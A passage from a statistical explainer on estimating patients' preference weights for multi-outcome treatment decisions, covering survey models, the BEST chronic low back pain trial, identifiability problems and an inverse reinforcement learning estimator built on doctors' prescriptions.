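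Three outcomes can be ranked in six ways, and each ranking fits a wide range of weights. Somebody with weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 could give the same ranking as somebody with weights of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04. The first person should accept almost any trade that raises the total score, while the second should accept very few that lower the score on the first outcome.

A clinic can turn importance ratings into weights, but the ratings don't require patients to give anything up. If a patient rates relief 9 out of 10 and clarity 3, dividing each rating by the total gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A patient who rates both outcomes 10 gets a weight of 0.5 for each, even if they would happily accept a foggy head for a night without pain. People also use the numbers differently, and "important" is unclear because clarity may be very important to someone in general, while the small loss of clarity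 that a particular drug causes is not. A paired question avoids this ambiguity by stating the size of the gain and the loss.

Rankings and ratings are still useful as extra evidence. If a patient ranks clarity first but repeatedly gives up a lot of it for a little relief, they have probably misunderstood one of the tasks, and a nurse can ask about it.

### Satisfaction after treatment

A patient's satisfaction with a treatment can also be evidence about their weights, if the clinic has recorded the outcomes. If treatment A gives someone relief of 8 and clarity of 4 and they are unhappy with it, they probably put a low weight on relief. If a treatment gives someone 6 on both, their utility is 6 whatever their weights are, so their satisfaction provides no evidence about w.

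Choosing the policy that satisfies the most patients, without learning their weights, can lower average utility because satisfaction doesn't increase steadily with utility. Suppose patients report being satisfied only when their utility is at least 5. As before, half of the patients have w = 0.8, which gives them 7.2 from A and 5.2 from B, so they are satisfied with either. The other half have w = 0.2 and get 4.8 from A and 5.8 from B, so they are satisfied only with B. A rule trained on these reports would give B to everyone, because B satisfies all of the patients and A satisfies half. Average utility would be 5.5, but the clinic could achieve 6.5 if it knew each patient's weight.

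The rule fails because the reports don't record how far utility is above or below the threshold. The first group would gain 2 points by moving from B to A, but their reports would stay the same. Even if the clinic knew every patient's weight, it couldn't tell from these reports that A is better for that group.

A seven-point scale preserves more of the differences, but results with the same rating still look equally good. Ratings also depend on what patients expected. Someone who hoped for a cure may give a lower rating than someone who expected nothing, even if their weights and outcomes are the same. *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations in which maximising the last satisfaction rating did worse than estimating weights when there were up to 2,400 patients, but better when there were 4,800.

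### The BEST trial

The Biomarkers for Evaluating Spine Treatments (BEST) trial, a two-stage SMART for people with chronic low back pain, combines paired choices, a ranking and satisfaction ratings. *The design and rationale of the Biomarkers for Evaluating Spine Treatments trial* (Mauck, Barth and colleagues, 2025) describes the main goal as finding out which patients respond best to which treatments. The four treatments are enhanced self-care, acceptance and commitment therapy (a form of psychotherapy), the drug duloxetine, and exercise with manual therapy.

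*Statistical Design and Rationale of the Biomarkers for Evaluating Spine Treatments* (Sperger, Kidwell and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which participants complete a two-week run-in and then receive a randomly chosen treatment for 12 weeks. The next step depends on two measures, and lower numbers are better on both. The PEG score averages three ratings from 0 to 10: pain intensity, interference with enjoyment of life, and interference with general activity. The second measure is the participant's overall impression of change, rated from 1 to 7.

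- Participants with an impression of 1 or 2 and a PEG score below 4 keep their treatment.
- Those with an impression of 1 or 2 but a PEG score of 4 or more keep it and add a randomly chosen one.
- Those with an impression of 3 or 4 either add or switch, at random.
- Those with an impression of 5 to 7 switch to a randomly chosen new treatment.

Participants who began with self-care never switch away from it, because they can't unlearn the skills. The second treatment period also lasts 12 weeks, and the main endpoint is the PEG score at week 24, when that period ends.

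Averaging the three ratings amounts to giving everybody the same equal weights. To learn how participants themselves would weigh the outcomes, the trial collects three kinds of answers, which Zitovsky and colleagues describe:

| | Before the first treatment | After 12 weeks, before the second | After 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 paired choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ranking of three outcomes | Yes | Yes | No |
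| Satisfaction with the latest treatment, 1 to 7 | No | Yes | Yes |

The paired choices come from a version of the CAPER questionnaire with its attributes changed to focus on outcomes. Each patient's last satisfaction rating comes too late to influence their own treatment, but it helps the analyst work out how weights, outcomes and satisfaction are related, which makes other patients' earlier ratings easier to interpret.

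A participant's weights can also affect which treatments they are eligible for at the second stage. Two people with identical PEG ratings may report different overall impressions because one cares mainly about pain and the other about activity. The analyst must therefore include the impression score in each participant's history. Within each response group, participants still receive a randomly assigned new treatment.

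Zitovsky and colleagues expected at least 600 participants. Sperger and colleagues planned to enrol about 820 so that 630 would complete the trial. In their simulations, 630 gave an 81% chance of finding a policy that achieves at least 90% of the best possible value. The UNC Collaborative Studies Coordinating Center's *Biomarkers for Evaluating Spine Treatment* lists 1,014 participants at 12 centres between 2022 and 2024, more than planned. But the simulations covered only the PEG score. *A SMART Clinical Trial for Chronic Lower Back Pain* (Sperger and Kosorok, 2024) lists balancing several outcomes by participants' preferences as a secondary objective. Estimating the preference weights adds another source of error, so the 81% doesn't apply to a policy based on them.

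### How well stated choices match real ones

People don't always do what they say they would. Researchers call the gap *hypothetical bias* when it arises because the imagined choice has no real consequences for the respondent. *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018) identified eight studies that compared predictions from choice experiments with real decisions, and combined the results of six. The predictions were right for 88% of the people who took up an option but for only 34% of those who did not.

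Suppose 100 people are offered a vaccine and 50 accept it. At those rates, a choice experiment would correctly predict 44 of the 50 acceptances and 17 of the refusals. It would predict 77 acceptances in total and be right about 61 of the 100 people. That accuracy would not be enough in the pain example, where the survey had to be right more than two-thirds of the time to do better than giving A to everyone.

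We shouldn't apply that figure directly to weights. Someone who exaggerates how willing they are to get vaccinated may still accurately report how they weigh pain against a foggy head. When both options in a question are treatments, a general tendency to say yes doesn't favour either. Six studies are also a small sample for estimating a general rate.

Real choices are also an imperfect standard. *Do patients' preferences prevail in hospital selection?* compares people's stated hospital choices with their actual choices, taken from insurance claims. The claims did not record hospital recommendations, so a patient who followed their doctor's suggestion might appear to contradict their survey answers even if their preferences had not changed.

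Prediction quality also depends on the analysis. *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* tested choice experiments about flu vaccination and bowel cancer screening, with 1,200 respondents for each. Such experiments can predict choices if the model at least allows for differences in what people value and in how consistently they answer, according to Esther de Bekker-Grob of Erasmus University Rotterdam in *Can Discrete Choice Experiment Technique Predict Real-World Healthcare Decisions?* (2019), an announcement from ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. Sex, skill with numbers, decision-making style, and attitude to and experience of the treatment explained part of these differences. Consistency matters because someone who answers the four questions in the first table at random will accept about half of the trades, which looks like a weight of 0.5.

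To check whether answers are stable, researchers ask the same questions again later. In *Discrete choice experiment with duration versus time trade-off*, Xie, Wu and Chen (2022) repeated their interviews after two weeks. A low percentage of identical answers doesn't necessarily mean that a patient's weights have changed. If the weights stay the same and the patient picks the better option with probability p each time, the two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 82% when p is 0.9 and 50% when p is 0.5. Answers therefore agree least often on the questions that are most informative about the patient. Comparing weights estimated separately from each round is a better check. *Test-Retest Reliability of Discrete Choice Experiment for Valuations of QLU-C10D Health States*, a study of a cancer questionnaire in Germany and France, examines the consistency of both the individual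 choices and the resulting utility estimates.

A person's weights may also actually change. In the CAPER surveys, preferences were linked to current pain, which suggests that weights could change as a patient recovers, but those surveys compared different people at one time. In BEST, the same people answer the same kinds of questions 12 weeks apart, with a treatment in between, so it should provide more direct evidence.

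### How many questions, when and for whom

The error in an estimated weight shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes about four times as many. With the answer probabilities assumed earlier, 12 questions spread evenly over the four trades in the first table would estimate a weight of 0.5 with a typical error of about 0.08. If all 12 were at the patient's own trade-off, the error would be about 0.06. Reducing the error from 0.08 to 0.04 would take 48 evenly spread questions, and many patients would stop concentrating long before finishing them. With three outcomes there are two separate weights to estimate, so the same 12 questions would have to cover both.

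For a single decision, a clinic may need far fewer questions. It can ask about the trade that the available treatments involve, then repeat the question at different levels, such as relief of 9 and clarity of 3 against relief of 6 and clarity of 5. If the patient answers the same way each time, further questions are unlikely to change the treatment. If the answers are mixed, the patient's weight is probably close to the threshold, where choosing the wrong treatment makes little difference to the patient. A trial needs a wider spread of questions because its designers don't yet know where the thresholds will be. Zitovsky and colleagues suggest designing the questions to reduce uncertainty about the weights as much as possible, but leave this for future work.

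The best time to ask is shortly before each treatment decision. Zitovsky and colleagues note that their method still works without answers from some stages, but its estimates are less precise. They also recommend asking about stable, long-term trade-offs instead of passing satisfaction with a treatment. Their model assumes that each patient has one fixed set of weights, so a second round of answers adds evidence about those same weights. If the weights have changed, combining the rounds produces a mixture of the old and new ones. A clinic should therefore ask again after a major change in a patient's health or daily life, and count the new answers more heavily.

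The prior also depends on who answers the questions in the study that the clinic relies on. In the earlier example, a yes to the question about a foggy head led to A at a clinic where half of all patients had w = 0.8. At a clinic where only 10% do, the same answer gives an average weight of 0.35, and the patient should take B. Zitovsky and colleagues advise researchers to match the study population to the patients who will use the results, since culture, region and economic circumstances can affect reported preferences. BEST accepted people who could not take one of the four treatments, but Sperger and colleagues warn that it may still include too few people with the most severe back pain, because taking part was demanding and some would have had to avoid more than one treatment.

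## Estimating weights from survey answers

To infer weights from the choices, ranks and ratings in a completed survey, an analyst needs a measurement model with answer probabilities, like the invented 90% and 30% in the foggy-head example. In practice nobody knows these probabilities beforehand, so the analyst has to estimate them from the same answers used to infer the weights.

### One trait and a set of yes-or-no questions

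Butler and colleagues took their model from item response theory, which educational testers use to infer a student's ability from right and wrong answers. Preference takes the place of ability. Each patient has one latent trait h, and the chance of a yes to question j is

P(yes to question j) = σ(a_j + b_j × h), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and it equals 0.5 when x is 0. The intercept a_j sets the chance that somebody with h = 0, who weighs the two outcomes equally, says yes. The slope b_j sets how quickly the chance of a yes changes with the trait. A slope of zero means the question is unrelated to preferences, and a negative slope means a yes is evidence of more weight on the second outcome. As before, the weight on the first outcome is Φ(h).

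Two questions from a simulation by Zhong and Wang show how much the slope matters. The table gives the chance of a yes at three weights:

| Question | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept 1.27, slope 2.96 | 23% | 78% | 98% |
| Intercept 0.42, slope 0.16 | 57% | 60% | 64% |

A patient with w = 0.2 is about 34 times as likely to answer no to the first question as a patient with w = 0.8, but only 1.2 times as likely to answer no to the second. Kosorok and colleagues call this a Rasch model, although Rasch's original version gave every question the same slope. Separate slopes are useful because they let questions that distinguish poorly between patients count for less.

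The model also requires a patient's answers to be independent of each other once h is known, so that we can multiply their probabilities. If two questions are nearly the same, this requirement fails, and the analyst counts one piece of evidence twice and becomes too confident about the weight. The simplest version also assumes that the medical record adds no information about h once the answers are known. Zhong and Wang show how to relax this assumption by adding patient characteristics to the formula. This would help if, for instance, people in severe pain said yes more often than others with the same weights.

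Once the intercepts and slopes are known, Butler and colleagues have a quick way to estimate one patient's trait. They find the h that solves

sum of b_j × σ(a_j + b_j × h) = sum of b_j over the questions answered yes

The right side is the patient's number of yeses, each counted in proportion to its slope. The left side is the number we would expect from somebody with trait h. This method takes very little computing, but the lack of a prior causes trouble in short surveys. If all the slopes are positive and a patient says yes to everything, the left side approaches the right side as h grows but never reaches it, so the estimate of h goes to infinity and the weight becomes 1. A full posterior avoids this because the prior keeps some probability on less extreme weights.

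The S-shaped curve is an assumption. Butler's dissertation proposes a more flexible version that uses monotone splines (smooth curves that never reverse direction) to estimate the preference and define the utility.

### Weights for three outcomes

Three outcomes need two latent numbers instead of one trait. In their simulation of the BEST back pain trial, Zitovsky and colleagues give each patient a v₁ and a v₂, both from a standard normal distribution, and convert them with a formula called the *softmax*:

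weight 1 = exp(v₁) / (exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + 1)

weight 2 = exp(v₂) / (exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + 1)

weight 3 = 1 / (exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + 1)

The weights are always positive and sum to one. The number exp(v₁) is the ratio of the first weight to the third, so a patient with v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0 has weights of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The third outcome has no latent number because adding the same constant to three latent numbers would leave the weights unchanged.

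The analyst assumes, probably unintentionally, that patients disagree less about comparisons with whichever outcome comes last. For 95% of patients, the ratio of weight 1 to weight 3 lies between about 1/7 and 7, but the ratio of weight 1 to weight 2 lies between about 1/16 and 16 because both v₁ and v₂ vary. Giving v₁ and v₂ a correlation of 0.5 would remove the difference.

For a paired choice, the model is Butler's with a second slope:

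P(choosing the first option in question j) = σ(a_j + b_j1 × v₁ + b_j2 × v₂)

A question that trades outcome 1 against outcome 3 should have a positive first slope and a second slope near zero. One that trades outcome 1 against outcome 2 should have slopes of similar size and opposite sign. The formula doesn't include the amounts described in the question, such as 3 points of relief for 2 of clarity, so the intercept and both slopes, which the analyst estimates from the data, have to account for them.

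For the ranking of outcomes, Zitovsky and colleagues use the *Mallows model*:

P(ranking r) = exp(−λ × d(r)) / (sum of exp(−λ × d) over all six rankings)

Here d(r) is the number of pairs of outcomes that the patient ranks in the opposite order to their true weights. It runs from 0 for a correct ranking to 3 for a complete reversal. The parameter λ describes how reliably people rank. If λ is 0, all six rankings are equally likely. Zitovsky and colleagues set λ to 0.5 in the first round of their simulation, which gives a 32% chance of a correct ranking, and to 2 in the second, which gives a 76% chance.

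This formula uses only the order of the weights, so it implausibly treats a patient with weights of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 as no more likely to swap two outcomes than one with weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The model also leaves out ties, although participants in BEST could give them. A tie would be good evidence that two weights are close.

Satisfaction ratings from 1 to 7 follow a *proportional-odds model*:

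P(rating of j or lower) = σ(c_j − s × utility), for j = 1 to 6

Utility is the weighted sum of the patient's most recent results. The six cut points c_j rise with j and set how common each rating is. The slope s is positive, so higher utility makes low ratings less likely. In the simulation, s is 0.5 after the first treatment, and the cut points run from 0.75 to 4.5 in steps of 0.75. Each extra point of utility then multiplies the odds of a rating above any given level by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. This factor is the same at every level, which gives the model its name.

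We can apply those numbers to the pain example, where treatment A gives a utility of 7.2 to a patient with w = 0.8 and 4.8 to a patient with w = 0.2. The first patient has an 11% chance of giving a rating of 1 or 2, and the second has a 29% chance. A low rating is therefore weaker evidence about w than the answer to a well-chosen paired question.

Every formula depends on the same two latent numbers, so the analyst can multiply the probabilities of a patient's choices, rankings and ratings together without first converting the rankings and ratings to a common scale.

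### Three answers worked by hand

Suppose a survey estimates how one patient weighs relief against one other outcome. The weight on relief can only be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and each value is equally likely before the survey. The chance of a pro-relief answer to any question equals the weight. The patient gives the pro-relief answer to the first two questions but not to the third.

| Weight | Prior | Chance of yes, yes, no | Prior × chance | Posterior |
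|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 | 0.011 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.042 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 1/3 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 | 0.043 | 0.45 |

The products in the fourth column sum to 0.095, and dividing each by this total gives the posterior. The posterior mean is 0.11 × 0.2 + 0.44 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8, or about 0.60. The standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the weight still is, is 0.20.

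The standard deviation was 0.24 before the survey, so the three answers have reduced the uncertainty only slightly. They make a weight of 0.2 unlikely but barely distinguish 0.5 from 0.8. The posterior mean is a little lower than the share of yeses (0.67) because the prior pulls it towards 0.5. If all three answers had been yes, the share would be 1 and the posterior mean 0.73.

### Estimating the question parameters and the weights

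The hand calculation assumed that we knew how the chance of a yes depends on the weight. In the BEST simulation, the analyst has to estimate 88 parameters. Each of the 24 paired choices has an intercept and two slopes, which makes 72 parameters. Each of the two rounds of ranking has one parameter, and each of the two satisfaction ratings has seven.

Patients' answers provide evidence about a question's slope even when nobody's weights are known. In the three-weight example, half of all answers to any question are yes. If two questions had nothing to do with preferences, 50% of patients would give the same answer to both. If the chance of a yes equals the patient's weight on both questions, 62% give the same answer, because patients with high weights tend to say yes twice and patients with low weights tend to say no twice. Stronger agreement across many patients therefore implies steeper slopes.

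One could try to estimate the question parameters and everybody's weights together, but that would add two unknowns for every patient, and each patient gives only a few dozen answers. Errors in the individual weights would distort the slopes, and recruiting more patients would bring in more unknowns. Zitovsky and colleagues instead average over the weights. For each patient, they take the probability of the answers under every possible set of weights and average these probabilities according to the prior. In the hand example, this average is the 0.095 at the foot of the calculation. Statisticians call it the *marginal likelihood*, or the likelihood with the weights integrated out. With θ for all the question parameters and e for a set of weights, the estimate of θ is the value that maximises

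sum over patients of log ∫ P(answers | e, θ) dΛ(e) + log prior(θ)

The integral is the average for one patient, and Λ is the prior distribution of weights. The treatments and outcomes need no model at this point because Zitovsky and colleagues assume that a patient's weights have no further influence on either once the recorded history is known.

The last term is a separate prior on the question parameters. Zitovsky and colleagues use a normal distribution, which penalizes large parameters. Without this prior, a few unusual answers in a small trial could produce implausibly steep slopes. The sum has one term for each patient and one for the prior, so the prior matters less as the trial grows. Zitovsky and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with two or three different prior widths. If the value of the resulting policy changes a lot, there is too little preference data for the number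 of parameters.

A computer searches for the maximum of this function by following its slope upward. Because there may be several peaks, Zitovsky and colleagues start the search from five random points and keep the best result. They also add a penalty that becomes very large if the cut points fall out of order or if s or λ becomes negative. With 600 simulated patients, this took about 100 seconds on one graphics processor.

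The analyst can then estimate each patient's weights by simulation, a technique called *Monte Carlo integration*. Zitovsky and colleagues draw 2,000 sets of weights from the prior and calculate the probability p of the patient's answers under each one. The estimate is

posterior mean = (sum of p × weights) / (sum of p)

This is the hand calculation with 2,000 candidates instead of three. It needs no column for the prior, because common weights are already drawn more often. The same draws also give the standard deviation, or the probability that a weight is above some threshold.

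For a decision at the second stage, the calculation uses only the answers the patient has given by then, but the question parameters can come from everybody's complete records, including their final satisfaction ratings. The calculation treats these estimated parameters as exact, so the posterior is somewhat too narrow, especially in small trials.

### Questions with several answers and preferences that change

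Zhong and Wang's method, APP-RL, handles two outcomes with a single trait, as Butler's model does, but its questions can have more than two possible answers. For a question with answers a, b and c, the model compares b and c with a:

log(P(b) / P(a)) = α_b0 + α_b1 × h

log(P(c) / P(a)) = α_c0 + α_c1 × h

Each α with a 0 is an intercept and each α with a 1 is a slope. A positive slope for c means that patients become more likely to choose c over a as they put more weight on the first outcome. One question from the simulations gives these chances:

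| Weight on first outcome | Answer a | Answer b | Answer c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 37% | 62% | 1% |
| 0.50 | 38% | 38% | 24% |
| 0.84 | 6% | 4% | 90% |

Having three answers makes it possible to distinguish patients with a weight of 0.16 from those with a weight of 0.50. If the survey had combined b and c into one answer, the two groups would have given it 63% and 62% of the time, which is too close to distinguish them.

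This model doesn't require the answers to have a natural order, so it suits questions such as "Which of these would bother you most?" But for a rating from 1 to 7, it needs 12 parameters, while the proportional-odds model needs seven.

Zhong and Wang estimate the parameters with an *expectation-maximisation* (EM) algorithm, as Butler and colleagues did. In the three-weight example, a patient who answered yes, yes, no counts as 0.11 of a patient with weight 0.2, 0.44 of a patient with weight 0.5 and 0.45 of a patient with weight 0.8. After dividing up every patient in this way, the analyst estimates each question's parameters as if the weights were known. The analyst then uses the new parameters to recalculate each patient's shares, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilise.

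In APP-RL the trait is continuous, so each round needs some approximation. Metropolis-Hastings, a random walk that spends more time at more likely values, samples from each patient's posterior. Gauss-Hermite quadrature replaces the integral over h with a weighted sum at a few fixed points, and the Newton-Raphson method then solves for the parameters. The fixed points work well for one trait, but ten points for one trait become 100 for two and 100,000 for five. Zitovsky and colleagues therefore expect such methods to scale less well than their own.

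Zhong and Wang then use Φ(ĥ) as the weight, where ĥ is a single estimate of the patient's trait h. Comparing treatments requires the average of Φ(h) instead. If the posterior for h is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.7, then Φ(1) is 0.84, but the average of Φ(h) is 0.79. Using Φ(ĥ) therefore gives patients whose traits are uncertain more extreme weights than the evidence justifies.

The biggest difference from Zitovsky and colleagues' method is that APP-RL has a separate trait for each stage and estimates it from that stage's survey alone. Zhong and Wang assume that the latest answers matter far more than earlier ones. Suppose our patient says yes, yes, no before the first treatment and no, no, no before the second. With the three-weight prior, estimating each stage separately gives 0.60 and then 0.27. Pooling all six answers, as we would if the weights were fixed, gives 0.36.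 For the second decision, 0.27 is the better estimate if the patient's priorities have changed, but otherwise it uses only half of the evidence and is probably too low.

A compromise would be to let the new trait depend partly on the old one. Using more of the history, as Butler's dissertation did, could help. Zhong and Wang's estimator ignores how well the first treatment went, even though second-stage preferences depend on it in their own simulations.

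### What the answers cannot determine

A model is *identified* if different parameter values always predict different patterns of answers. Otherwise, we could not tell which values are right even with data from an unlimited number of patients. Butler's formula is not identified, because the answers depend only on a_j + b_j × h. Each chance of a yes would stay the same if we doubled every patient's h and halved every slope b_j, or if we added 1 to every h and subtracted b_j from each intercept a_j.

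The usual solution is to set the mean of h to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. This is safe in educational testing, where the goal is often to compare students with each other. Here the choice affects treatment, because Φ(h) is supposed to be an actual weight. If h is standard normal, Φ(h) is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the analyst has assumed that a tenth of patients have weights below 0.1 and another tenth have weights above 0.9.

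If the true standard deviation of h is 0.5, a patient one standard deviation above the average has a true weight of Φ(0.5), or 0.69, but the analyst reports Φ(1), or 0.84. A mistake about the mean shifts everybody in the same direction. If the true mean of h is 0.5, the analyst reports a weight of 0.5 for the average patient, whose true weight is 0.69. Neither mistake worsens the fit to the answers. Yes-or-no questions with free intercepts and slopes can therefore show that one patient cares more about relief than another, but not how much clarity either would give up for it.

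Questions with stated amounts can fix this. A patient with w = 0.4 should be indifferent to giving up 2 points of clarity for 3 points of relief, and so should accept the trade half of the time. That weight corresponds to h = −0.25, so the intercept for this question must be 0.25 times its slope. A second question with a different trade adds another such condition, and two conditions are enough to determine the mean and spread of h. Neither Butler's model nor the BEST simulation includes these conditions, although the paired choices in BEST describe outcomes and might support them.

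The restrictions would make no sense for questions without a trade-off. In the schizophrenia example, Butler and colleagues used nine yes-or-no questions from the Drug Attitude Inventory. The answers may depend on how patients weigh symptoms against side effects, but also on whether they trust their doctors or dislike taking pills. The estimated trait is whatever the answers have in common, which may not be a preference. Luckett and colleagues warn that getting a composite outcome directly from patients is difficult without a high-quality instrument.

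The probabilities also don't determine the direction of h. Reversing the sign of every patient's h and of every slope leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but turns a weight of 0.8 into 0.2. The analyst can prevent this by requiring a positive slope on a question where yes clearly favours relief. In a simulation by Zitovsky and colleagues, the slopes had random signs, and the average error in the weights from Butler's method stayed near 0.2 as the sample grew from 100 to 1,500 patients. They don't explain why, but getting the direction wrong in about half of the runs could produce that result.

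With two latent numbers per patient, the paired choices alone determine the weights even less. Each patient is then a point on a plane, and rotating the points and the slopes together around the centre changes the weights but leaves the answers just as likely as before. The rankings and satisfaction ratings help because their formulas contain the weights of named outcomes. For example, a patient who is satisfied after good pain relief and poor activity provides evidence about the weight they give to pain in particular.

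Zitovsky and colleagues assume without proof that their full model is identified. In large simulated samples, their estimates came close to the true parameters, which supports the assumption in those settings. They also recommend generating artificial answers from the fitted model and comparing them with the real ones. This can reveal a badly shaped curve or a poor model of rankings, but it cannot detect a wrong scale or direction if the correct one would predict the same answers.

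### Careless answers that look like balanced weights

In the three-weight example, a patient who answers by tossing a coin can't be distinguished from a careful patient with a weight of 0.5, however many questions they answer. Guessing on only some of the questions pulls the estimated weight towards 0.5. Suppose a patient with w = 0.8 answers half of the questions properly and guesses the rest. The chance of a yes is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, so a very long survey would give an estimate of 0.65 with great confidence. For a patient with w = 0.2 who guesses on 70% of the questions, the estimate would be 0.41, just above the threshold for treatment A.

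If all patients are equally careless, the fitted slopes become flatter and the analyst correctly treats each answer as weaker evidence. But these models give all patients the same slopes, so when some patients are careful and others are not, the analyst relies too much on the careless patients' answers and too little on the careful ones'.

Asking about several different trades helps distinguish a careful patient from one who answers by coin toss. In the table of paired questions, a patient should accept the four trades when w is above 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, respectively. A careful patient with w = 0.5 and a coin-tosser both accept two trades on average. But under the table's assumed answer probabilities, the careful patient accepts the first two and rejects the others about 48% of the time, compared with 6% for the coin-tosser. An analyst could use this difference to estimate a separate consistency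 parameter for each patient, but that takes more answers per patient. In a short survey, it may be more realistic to identify the patients with the least consistent answers and ask them again.

### When the prior is wrong

A short survey leaves a lot of work for the prior. To see how much, let the weight be any number between 0 and 1, and keep the assumption that the chance of a yes equals the weight. A convenient family of priors, the *beta distributions*, has the same effect as answers that the patient has already given:

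posterior mean = (yeses in the prior + yeses in the survey) / (answers in the prior + answers in the survey)

A prior that makes all weights equally likely counts as one yes and one no. After yes, yes, no, the mean is (1 + 2) / (2 + 3) = 0.60, and the standard deviation is 0.20, the same as with three possible weights. Now suppose the clinic takes its prior from a study of people who mostly wanted clear heads, and that this prior counts as two yeses and six noes, with a mean of 0.25. The table shows how the estimates differ when two-thirds of a patient's answers are yes:

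| Answers | All weights equally likely | Prior mean of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 yeses out of 3 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 8 out of 12 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 20 out of 30 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 200 out of 300 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

After three answers, the first prior leads to treatment A and the second to treatment B. After 12 answers, both lead to A, but the estimates still differ by 0.14. Zitovsky and colleagues recommend such pairings of prior and answer model where they fit, because they require no simulation. The version for three or more outcomes uses the *Dirichlet distribution*.

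More answers from the same patient reduce the influence of this prior, but more patients do not. A trial with 5,000 participants can estimate the question parameters very accurately and still provide little information about the weights of someone who has answered three questions. Assuming the wrong distribution of weights can also distort the estimates of the question parameters. When Zitovsky and colleagues simulated weights from a Dirichlet distribution but fitted the normal model, increasing the sample from 300 to 4,800 patients reduced the error in the estimated weights by only 7%, compared with 72% under the correct distribution.

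Zitovsky and colleagues suggest trying several distributions of weights. The analyst fits the model with each distribution on some patients and keeps the one that makes the other patients' answers most probable. This can work when the distributions differ in shape. If they differ only in centre or spread, adjusting the model's free intercepts and slopes can make yes-or-no answers equally probable under all of them. The comparison then needs questions with known trade-offs.

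## Estimating weights from observed choices

A clinic without survey answers can still use its prescriptions as evidence about weights. Luckett and colleagues built an estimator for this that needs only records of each patient's characteristics, treatment and outcomes.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers what someone is aiming for from the decisions they make. It looks for a score that would explain an expert's decisions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known score and looks for the decisions that maximise it. Researchers have used it to study navigation and human movement, and users' choices between chatbot replies are similar evidence. These methods usually assume that all the decisions come from one setting. In medicine, both the aim and the expert's success can differ from patient to patient, so Luckett and colleagues describe their approach as inverse reinforcement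 learning with multiple environments.

### A model of doctors who sometimes choose badly

Let x₁, x₂ and so on stand for the characteristics in a patient's record, such as age or current symptoms. The weight on the first outcome is

w(x) = σ(θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …)

Here σ is the logistic function from the survey models. Suppose the only characteristic is whether the patient drives, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. With θ₀ = 0.4 and θ₁ = −0.8, the weight on relief is 0.60 for patients who don't drive and 0.40 for patients who do.

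Given that weight, one of the two treatments has the higher expected utility for the patient. The doctor picks it with probability

ρ(x) = σ(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

The chance of a good choice can therefore also vary between patients. For instance, doctors might do worse with patients who have several illnesses. An earlier method assumed that every patient got the best treatment. Luckett and colleagues note that if this were true, there would be no need to estimate a better policy.

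### From prescriptions to an estimate

The probability of one patient's record is a product of three terms:

P(characteristics) × P(treatment | characteristics) × P(outcomes | characteristics, treatment)

Luckett and colleagues assume that θ and β affect only the middle term, so the other two drop out of the comparison between possible weights. The middle term is ρ(x) if the doctor chose the treatment that is best under w(x), and 1 − ρ(x) otherwise. Let m be 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Then the likelihood is

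L(θ, β) = product over patients of ρ(x)^m × (1 − ρ(x))^(1 − m)

To find m, the analyst needs to know which treatment is best for each patient, and that depends on the treatments' true effects as well as on θ. Luckett and colleagues use estimated effects in place of the true ones, so the result is a *pseudo-likelihood*.

When everybody has the same weight, the procedure is simple:

1. Fit a regression for each outcome, and use it to predict every patient's results under both treatments.
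2. Pick a candidate weight, and work out the best treatment for each patient at that weight.
3. Mark each prescription as a match or a mismatch, and fit a logistic regression that predicts matches from the patients' characteristics. This gives the best β for that weight.
4. Repeat for a grid of weights from 0 to 1, and keep the weight with the highest pseudo-likelihood.

The analyst can't find the best weight by following the slope of the pseudo-likelihood, a method that works for the survey models. The pseudo-likelihood changes in jumps, because a small change in the weight has no effect unless it crosses some patient's threshold.

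A grid search becomes impractical when the weight depends on several characteristics. With six coefficients and 20 values for each, it would require 64 million logistic regressions. Luckett and colleagues instead take a random walk through possible values of θ. Each step adds random noise to the current value. They always accept a step that raises the pseudo-likelihood and sometimes accept one that lowers it, so the walk can leave a local maximum. In the simulations, they took 10,000 steps and kept the value with the highest pseudo-likelihood.

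### An example with 200 prescriptions

Suppose a clinic has treated 100 younger and 100 older patients for pain. Treatment A gives the younger patients 3 more points of relief than B but 2 fewer points of clarity, so A is better for them when w is above 0.4. It gives the older patients only 1.5 more points of relief and 3.5 fewer points of clarity, so their threshold is 0.7. The doctors gave A to 80 of the younger patients and 30 of the older ones.

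If everybody has the same weight and the doctors are equally reliable with both groups, there are three cases:

| Shared weight | Best treatment | Matches among younger | Matches among older | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | B for everyone | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.7 | A for younger, B for older | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Above 0.7 | A for everyone | 80 | 30 | 110 |

A weight between 0.4 and 0.7 fits far better than one in either of the other two ranges, with a log-likelihood of −112.5 compared with −137.6 for each of the others. If the weight is between 0.4 and 0.7, the doctors chose well 150 times out of 200, or 75% of the time.

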